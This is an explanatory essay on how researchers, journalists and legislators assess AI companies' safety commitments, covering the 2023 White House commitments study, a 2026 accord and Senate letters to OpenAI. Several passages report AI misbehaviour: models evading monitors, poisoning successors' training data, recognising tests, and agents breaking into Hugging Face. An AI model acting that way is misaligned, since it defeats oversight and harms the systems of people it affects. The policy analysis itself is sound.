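# Asking AI companies what they are doing about safety: public commitments, disclosures and how to evaluate the answers

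## Who asks AI companies about safety, and what kinds of answer they get

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and several Chinese firms build competing models. Lawmakers and researchers call these companies frontier developers. Their models can write software and find security holes in it, and people outside the companies want to know what keeps the models from doing serious harm. The companies answer with public promises, technical reports, replies to questionnaires, accounts of accidents and legal filings. Much of what outsiders know about safety at these companies comes from those answers.

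One question to ask an AI company is whether it tests a new model before its own staff use it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of testing and refinement before a possible public release. Researchers call this internal deployment. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a faulty or compromised model doing research inside a company could insert exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors.

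The most direct public answer came from a questionnaire for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The institute asked companies whether outside experts finished their safety tests before or after "broad internal deployment", meaning normal use by many teams. OpenAI answered "After", though it may have run its own tests earlier. Asked what testing it requires before broad internal use, OpenAI chose "Other" over the four set answers and described software that monitors its internal coding agents (programs that write and run code with little supervision). Readers still can't tell which tests, if any, have to come first. When the institute asked about outside tests for the previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), the companies' answers included before, after and partly before.

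Reporters have received vaguer replies. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) recounts that in November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that recent advances had raised doubts about whether the companies could safely release future models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, an Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may hold back releases even when that is costly. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, but neither reply, as the newspaper reports it, describes a test.

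Anthropic gave investors a more pessimistic answer when it first sold shares to the public that month. It acknowledged in its filing that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state a quarterly summary, which the public does not see. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies which facts about internal use a company has to disclose.

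### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can buy access to most released models and test them. An unreleased model stays on the company's own computers, as do the results of staff tests on it, and the company chooses which results to publish. Companies have a better excuse for silence about security, because a public description of how they guard and monitor their models would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could use the same description to evade the safeguards.

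It is also hard to find out how many people work on safety at each company and how much the company spends on it. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff work on safety research. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without giving a number. Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending in its draft prospectus, according to the Hindustan Times article *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It had separately disclosed that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July, but a single week is weak evidence of the share over a year.

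Charnock and colleagues propose questions that would fill part of the gap. They would ask how long models inside the company work without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get a model to fool its monitors. To protect trade secrets, they suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted reviewers. That seems workable, but they concede that companies may still be reluctant to answer honestly if the answer would look bad.

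The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in telling Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into whether companies keep their own safety commitments. This is close to right for unreleased models but overstated for released ones, which outsiders can test.

### What each asker can compel

The public and journalists cannot force AI companies to answer questions about safety. A reporter's best leverage is a source inside the company, but companies have at times made it financially risky to talk. TIME's *Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections* describes a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and feared that giving an interview could cost him equity worth millions of dollars, even after the company had said it would not enforce its non-disparagement agreement. Sources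 can avoid this problem by staying anonymous, but then readers cannot check who they are or what they saw.

Researchers who publish scores can threaten a company's reputation, which works if the company cares about its score. Five of nine companies completed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. The institute is not neutral either, as it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk. In its 2025 survey form, the Future of Life Institute (2025) told companies to leave out confidential information because it planned to publish every response in full, so the survey can collect only what companies are willing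 to make public. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, an intergovernmental questionnaire, is also voluntary and consists partly of tick boxes.

Customers can write safety terms into a contract or switch to another provider. Some have considerable leverage. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and that many large clients have no long-term contract. An AI company's answers to such customers usually stay private.

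Under US securities law, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a prospectus, the document a company publishes when it sells shares. This gives lawyers a reason to list every hazard they can think of, so a long list is weak evidence that the company expects any particular item on it. Specific admissions deserve more attention. A company selling shares has no commercial reason to invent a problem like the one Anthropic conceded in its draft. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said that models may recognise when someone is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

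Legislators can write letters, hold hearings and, through a committee, issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Nobody is obliged to answer a letter alone. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and a request for records about a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) gives the deadline as October 1. The first public response was an emailed statement. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI had investigated extensively and had already published a detailed report. Hawley's complaint was that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its account.

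Regulators and prosecutors have the strongest tools. They can issue binding demands for information and take a company to court, where a judge can order it to produce internal records. But they need a law that covers the subject, and the law on internal deployment is patchy. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's main AI law applies to models that a company uses only internally. US senators were still debating in September 2026 whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Governments can also make non-binding requests. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to submit advanced models for federal testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners,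 an arrangement that MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes as voluntary.

### The documents in which companies answer

Five types of document carry most of the answers.

| Document | What it normally contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise about safety that no law compels the company to make | Nobody by default; researchers and legislators may compare it with later conduct |
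| Safety framework | The dangerous capabilities a company tests for, the thresholds at which it requires stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards are | Mostly the company itself; some frameworks provide for outside review |
| System card (some companies say model card) | Test results, known problems and safeguards for one model, published with it | The company writes it; outside testers contribute some findings |
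| Risk report | An argument, with evidence, about how much danger the company's models pose, including models in use only inside the company | Sometimes an outside reviewer who sees internal material |
| Incident report | An account of a harmful or unauthorised event: what happened, why, and what the company changed | Victims, investigators or outside reviewers, if they can get the records |

A system card can be very long. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers safeguards, cybersecurity, the model's behaviour in extreme situations and its ability to help create dangerous weapons, among other things. Outside testers supply some of the evidence in these cards, but they do not control the text. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has "the final say" over what goes into its system cards, and Google DeepMind said the same of its model cards. OpenAI lets evaluators publish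 freely on tests they run independently after release, but they need its approval to publish results from before release.

Risk reports raise a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed one of Anthropic's with access to existing internal materials and answers from staff, an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a model. The public gets less information. In a 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, Anthropic said that it keeps an unredacted version internally, which contains proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and analyses still under revision. These are all plausible reasons to redact a report, but readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or the company.

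Outsiders largely have to take a company's word for whether it follows its safety framework. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented its framework, while Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented" and OpenAI chose "Implementation in progress". OpenAI's more modest answer may equally reflect a stricter reading of the question or slower progress.

### Four kinds of statement

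Any of these documents can mix promises about future conduct, descriptions of a procedure, reports of a result, and opinions or plans. For each of these, it matters whether the claim is checkable, meaning that a reader can say in advance what evidence would show it to be false. A claim can be checkable even if nobody outside the company can get that evidence. OpenAI's answer, "After", is checkable because the dates of the tests and of staff access would show whether it is true, but OpenAI holds those dates. The answer is credible because it doesn't make the company look good.

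On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic would break this promise if it released a system while its own safety staff lacked that confidence. But Amodei named no test or level of confidence, so Anthropic decides when it has waited long enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. If he is right, Anthropic told investors something different from what Amodei promised the public.

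Older pledges stated more clearly when they would apply. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders quoted several back to the companies, including Meta's 2025 statement that it would stop development if a model reached a "critical" risk threshold that it could not mitigate. "That moment is here," he wrote, according to IBTimes UK's *Sanders Warns AI Bosses To 'Stand by Your Words'*. His claim does not establish that a model has crossed the threshold, which Meta's framework defines. The evidence for that would come largely from Meta's own tests.

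Descriptions of procedures are easier to state precisely, but a single word can change what they claim. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its monitoring system runs across "all standard internal coding agent deployments". One standard session that the system never reviewed would prove this false, though OpenAI could reply that the session was not standard. Such descriptions sometimes contain errors. Anthropic (2026) published a risk report on April 7 and amended it three days later to clarify that its red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic made the correction itself, and readers of the first version had no way to notice the error.

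A reported result is easiest to check if the model is on sale, because someone else can repeat the test. Otherwise, checking it requires the raw scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 originally contained wrong numbers for a test named Claude Code Impossible Tasks. The company published the right numbers in a later document that August and corrected the card in September. A correct score can still mislead if it belongs to a different version of the model. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind ticked a box saying that it had changed its model after the final safety tests and had documented every change. In the comment beneath, it wrote that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention the changes, which it called very minor. It added that it regarded the earlier Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had a fuller report, as its last new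 flagship.

Opinions and plans are the hardest answers to check. OpenAI wrote in the same survey that it was "accelerating work across evaluations, safeguards, and operating procedures" for internal use. It gave no starting point or date, so almost any activity would fit that description. When the institute asked Z.ai whether it had a plan for keeping highly advanced AI controllable, the company answered that it had one internally but had not published it because the field was developing so fast. An employee who looked for the plan and found none could show that answer to be false. Whether the plan would work is a matter of opinion until Z.ai publishes it, and probably for some time afterwards.

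## The White House commitments of 2023 and whether companies kept them

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises about AI safety to President Biden's White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The three-page document that sets out the promises has no penalties for breaking them, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them. The most thorough check was an outside study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 signatories on what they had published.

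| Commitment | What the companies promised | Is the wording checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To attack their own models, and let outsiders do so, in search of risks such as weapons development, hacking and harm to society | Partly. The text lists the risks but sets no amount of testing |
| 2. Information sharing | To tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Partly. Membership of a forum is public, but most of what members share is not |
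| 3. Model weight security | To protect unreleased weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against hackers and disloyal staff | Yes, but the company holds the evidence |
| 4. Third-party reporting | To offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find flaws | Yes. A bounty has to be public to work |
| 5. Watermarking | To mark AI-generated sound and images and offer tools that detect them | Yes, by testing the products |
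| 6. Public reporting | To publish each model's capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, risks and test results | Yes. A reader can look for each item |
| 7. Research on societal risks | To empower safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children | Hardly. Almost any activity would fit |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, and help citizens understand AI | Hardly. The text sets no minimum |

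The sixth commitment has the clearest wording. Companies promised reports that would include "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", so anyone can check a report for those results. The seventh is the vaguest, since its signatories only "commit generally" to things like protecting children. Wang and colleagues point out that a company could do that by blocking AI-generated abuse material or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot, which are very different activities.

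It is also unclear which models the promises cover. The July text applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind its rivals could argue that the promises didn't apply to its models. The September version closes most of this loophole by comparing a new model with the same company's most advanced model.

### How the researchers turned promises into scores

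Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the original wording, each worth one point or none. Seven indicators cover public reporting, three cover model weight security and two cover third-party reporting. Public reporting therefore accounts for 23% of the possible score and weight security only 10%. A company that publishes a lot can score well while revealing almost nothing about its security.

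They then collected evidence only from what each company had published by December 31, 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They began with documents such as model cards, safety frameworks and blog posts. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they also asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might count, and read the sources it returned. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

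Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The team also refined its criteria as disagreements came up, which probably made the scores more consistent but meant that it settled some criteria after seeing the evidence.

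OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. OpenAI lost points on detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses, empowering its safety teams, and helping citizens understand AI, where none of the 16 companies earned the point.

The average differs between versions of the paper. The abstract on the journal's web page gives 52%, a revised preprint gives 53%, and the published paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. The 53.3% figure is the best one to cite. One percentage point is about five of the 480 scores, so a few revised judgments could explain the change. The individual company scores printed in the published paper average 52.5%, so some inconsistency remains.

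Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, did much better than the others, averaging 74.4% against 40.7%. Membership itself could earn a company two points under information sharing, but this accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The first seven signatories also outscored the eight that joined in September 2023, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business practices better. But six of the first seven are also the forum's six members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7%, so signing early may have had little to do with the higher average.

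The study does not show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Some companies were probably doing much of this work already and would have continued without making the promises. Measuring the effect would require knowing what each company did before it signed and what it added afterwards.

In 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. The scores largely agree with this, but both exercises rely on what companies chose to say, so neither independently confirms the other.

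### How a company wins or loses a point

One of the stricter indicators concerns access to a model's weights, which companies had promised to limit to staff who need it. Cohere had stated publicly that only authorised employees who need access for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. The scorers gave it no point because securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. That distinction is reasonable, but judging by their written justifications, the scorers do not seem to have applied it evenly. They gave Google the point for access controls that admit only staff with a business need, citing a general document called *How Google protects its production services*.

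The indicator for joining a forum to share safety information is much more lenient. All 16 companies earned the point because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by the federal standards agency NIST. They did not have to show that they had shared anything there. Apple earned only four points in total, including this one. A separate indicator covers forums that do pass on information about risks. The scorers gave no credit for the consortium on that indicator because it was not clear that members exchange such information. Seven companies earned that point, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum.

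The scoring was lenient in a different way on watermarking. Eight of the 16 companies, including Cohere, got all four points by default because their flagship models produce neither sound nor images, which left them nothing to watermark. Leaving these 32 points out of the calculation would lower the overall average from 53.3% to 50%. Apple did have models that generate such content, and it scored zero. It had said that it intended to label AI-generated images, but the scorers found no evidence that it had.

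The scorers also gave credit for helpful steps without deducting for harmful ones. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but this did not affect the score. They were trying to apply a consistent minimum standard to very vague wording, and a stricter standard would have required them to invent a promise the companies never made.

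The scorers sometimes rejected a company's own account of how it had met a commitment. Meta said it had met the one on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers counted that as public reporting, and required information sharing to go beyond what is publicly available. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but lost the point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

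### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, the main objection to their study, and point out that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything.

For that reason, a zero on public reporting is more damaging than a zero elsewhere. Amazon, Apple and Google all described how they had red-teamed their models, but according to the detailed scores, none reported the results. The commitment was to publish those results, so not doing so comes close to breaking it. The companies' best defence would be that the models were not powerful enough for the commitment to apply.

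Zeros on model weight security are much weaker evidence. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored nothing: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. (The results section of the published paper gives the average as 22.9%, but this must be a mistake, because with 11 zeros and no company above two thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%.) Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so companies have good reason to be discreet about their security. Some of the 11 also had little to protect. Several mostly do not develop their own models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, whereas the commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights.

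Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could have disclosed more. Anthropic stated that it has a programme for insider risk. OpenAI and Microsoft each described a secure research environment and a procedure for controlling access. Statements this general seem very unlikely to help an attacker. The reply is therefore a sound objection to companies that said nothing at all, though it doesn't show that their security was poor.

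General statements prove very little. A company that described an access procedure but never enforced it would still have earned the point. So the scores can be wrong in both directions, and a company with excellent security whose lawyers limit what it discloses could score below a careless company that publishes more.

Companies could publish more useful facts about security at little risk. A company could say roughly how many employees can copy a full set of weights and how often it reviews who has that access. It could name the outside firm that last tested its defences and give the date of the test. It could also say what kind of attacker it designed those defences to stop, since keeping out a lone criminal is much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence service. It could promise to announce any theft of weights within a fixed number of days. It should not publish network layouts,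 the names of staff with access or unrepaired weaknesses. These disclosures would not prove that the weights are safe, but outsiders could check most of them, unlike a general statement that the company takes security seriously.

The paper recommends that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. Commitments should also fit the company's role, so that a firm that trains no models does not promise to protect model weights. Finally, they should let the public check the results, for instance through a report six months after signing. Wang and colleagues praise a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments, including the safety promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, beside the actions it has taken on each. The page is Anthropic's own account of its conduct, but it at least gives outsiders specific claims to dispute.

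The scores are also nearly two years old. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. In May 2026, the US government announced that it would also evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Google and Microsoft would probably earn the point now. xAI did not sign the 2023 commitments.

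### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All of their companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

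Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to put in place. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keeps them from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team verifies that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls separately. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure the company resolves the issues they raise.

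Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, so a company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment, as with the 2023 commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little unfair, because the accord's third layer has an auditor check the company's controls, and the 2023 commitments had no equivalent. Zuckerberg described the accord as a starting point for industry-wide standards, and its text allows for its measures later becoming law.

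The accord is more precise than its predecessor in some places. For example, whether a company has hired an outside auditor or set up a board committee has a yes-or-no answer. But the auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, and the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards, but until they agree, two companies with very different levels of safety could both pass their audits.

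The accord also fits its signatories better. It covers developers of frontier models, while the 2023 commitments applied equally to OpenAI and to companies that barely train models. Nvidia is still an odd fit because it mainly makes chips, though it does train its own models.

The accord has improved least on public verification. The auditor reports to the board committee, and neither Hindustan Times nor Yeni Şafak mentions any duty to publish the findings. The stated aim is to give customers and the public more confidence in AI systems, but it is hard to see how findings the public never reads would do that. In August 2026, the White House would not comment on whether it would release its own newly finished framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

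Someone scoring the accord as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments could start by asking who the auditor is, who chose it and who pays it. They could also ask who sits on the board committee, when the last audit finished, and how many of the problems it found are still open. A company could answer all of these questions without helping anyone steal a model, so it would have far less excuse for scoring zero here than on weight security.

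## Legislators' letters to OpenAI and Google about two specific promises

US senators wrote to OpenAI in 2024 to ask about its pledge to devote a fixed share of its computing power to safety research, and British parliamentarians wrote to Google in 2025 to complain about a late safety document. Both promises were specific but hard to check, because OpenAI had never published the amount its percentage was based on, and Google disagreed with its critics about what counts as deploying a model.

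### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by its cofounder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its job was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are, which OpenAI thought might arrive within the decade. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means computing power, which AI companies get mainly from specialised chips.

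The words "secured to date" make the promise much smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of capacity by July 2023 and its capacity later grew to 1,000. Setting aside 20 units would keep the promise as worded, but that would be 2% of the later capacity. Someone who remembered the pledge as "a fifth of OpenAI's computing power" would expect 200 units.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One said that OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The table uses invented numbers to show what each reading would mean if capacity grew from 100 units to 1,000 over four years.

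| Reading of the promise | Year 1 (capacity 100) | Year 2 (250) | Year 3 (500) | Year 4 (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% of capacity | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| A fifth of all capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The wording of 2023 fits any of the first three rows. It does not fit the fourth, which is how many people understood it.

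OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to Quartz (2026). Spending is a poor measure of capacity because prices and chips change, but a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in mid-2023 is almost certainly a small share of what it has now.

### What the team received

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned, and OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. All of Kahn's sources said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, including "flex" compute, the extra capacity that researchers can ask for between quarterly budgets. Five of them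 said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

These sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but people who gave their names supported part of their account. Leike wrote on X after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), another former employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Neither gave a percentage, but according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, the share of the July 2023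 amount would be somewhat larger, but still far below 20%.

So the team was very likely short of compute. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the wording doesn't prevent the company from leaving most of the work until the end. But it is hard to believe that this was the plan, because nobody seems to have told the team about such a schedule, and OpenAI then dissolved the group it had called its "chief basic research bet".

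### What the senators asked and what OpenAI answered

Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent Altman a letter with 12 questions on July 22, 2024, and gave OpenAI until August 13 to answer (U.S. Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. The table compares seven of the questions with his reply. The other five were about preventing theft of models, protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, monitoring models after release, publishing assessments of their effects, and meeting the White House commitments.

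| Question | OpenAI's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honour the 20% commitment? What steps is it taking, or what share does safety research get instead? | It continues to uphold the commitment, which covers safety work across the company | Partly answered, with no steps or amounts |
| 2. Will it refrain from enforcing permanent agreements that forbid staff to criticise the company? | Yes, except where the company and the employee have both agreed not to criticise each other | Answered |
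| 3. Will it remove other terms that could punish critics, such as a power to stop them selling their shares? | It has never cancelled anyone's vested equity (shares already earned) and will not do so | Avoided |
| 4. How can employees raise concerns, and have any raised concerns about cybersecurity? | Employees have ways to raise concerns | Partly answered; the second half avoided |
| 7. Can independent experts test its systems before release? | More than 100 outside experts helped assess the risks of its GPT-4o model | Answered |
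| 8. Will independent experts take part in its testing and governance? | A new safety and security committee is reviewing its processes | Partly answered |
| 9. Will it let US government agencies test its next major model before release? | No commitment in the letter | Avoided |

The next day, Altman went further on the ninth question, writing on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI and the institute had an agreement by the end of the year.

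The reply to the third question seems to answer it but does not address the senators' question about employees being unable to sell their shares. Even if OpenAI kept its promise never to cancel an employee's shares, the employee could still have been unable to sell them, because OpenAI was private and staff depended on the sales it arranged.

On the first question, the senators made things easier for OpenAI by misquoting its promise. They asked about 20% of its computing resources for "research on AI safety", leaving out the words "secured to date" and the specific subject of superhuman AI. Kwon restored the first limit by referring to the resources OpenAI "had secured", but he replaced the four years with "a multi-year period", which has no end date. He also wrote that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated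 To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reproduces Altman's post, which again omits "secured" and promises "at least 20% of the computing resources", taken literally a far larger amount than Kwon had promised the day before.

Kwon was partly right about who the compute was for. The 2023 announcement said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but the 20% was for the problem of controlling superhuman AI, and the announcement described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI can count all its safety work, it could meet the target partly with work it was doing before it made the promise.

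The seventh answer has a different weakness, because the number of experts does not show whether they had enough time for testing, which is disputed. *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (Press Herald, 2024) reports that an OpenAI representative had said the company "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week, while a spokesperson denied that it had cut corners.

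OpenAI could have settled the first question with a few figures. The most important was how much compute it had secured by July 5, 2023, and whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It could also have said how much of the promised fifth it had used, for which projects, and how much it planned to use in each remaining year. If the total was a trade secret, OpenAI could have published only the percentage used. The senators would have learned most of what they needed to know from a statement such as "we have used 3% of the promised amount," which would not have revealed how many chips the company had. The type of chip also matters, because an old chip does much less computation in an hour than a new one.

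The questions about exit agreements mattered because employees could have supplied some of these figures. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote separately to OpenAI on August 1, concerned that its agreements "may be stifling your employees" from making legally protected disclosures to regulators. He asked what OpenAI had changed and whether the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was investigating it. OpenAI replied that it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms in May and that its whistleblower policy protected reports to government. Grassley's staff had asked for the agreements in July, but Press Herald reports that OpenAI had not yet provided them.

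### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it "experimental". It first offered the model to paying subscribers in its chatbot app, then opened it to free users within a week. Google had not yet published a model card. Tulsee Doshi, a product head for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch in early April that experimental releases were a limited way to gather feedback. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model left its trial stage and became generally available. Google published a short card on April 16, 22 days after the release, and a fuller version on April 28. It declared the model generally available on June 17.

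That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made in Seoul in 2024, including one to be open about how it assesses its models. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible and to set a timetable for publishing safety reports. They also asked it to say which government bodies and other outsiders tested each model, and when.

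Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It added that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In that statement, Google did not define deployment, give a timetable for reports, or say whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 before or after its release.

Google's first card was 22 days late by the parliamentarians' definition of deployment and two months early by Google's. Google's position has some merit, because a company may change an experimental model repeatedly, and a card written on the first day could soon be out of date. But labelling a model experimental doesn't make it less useful to someone who wants help with a cyberattack. If the tests were already complete, as Doshi said, Google could have published the results with a date and a note that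 the model might change. The release is also hard to describe as limited, since it was open to anyone with a free account.

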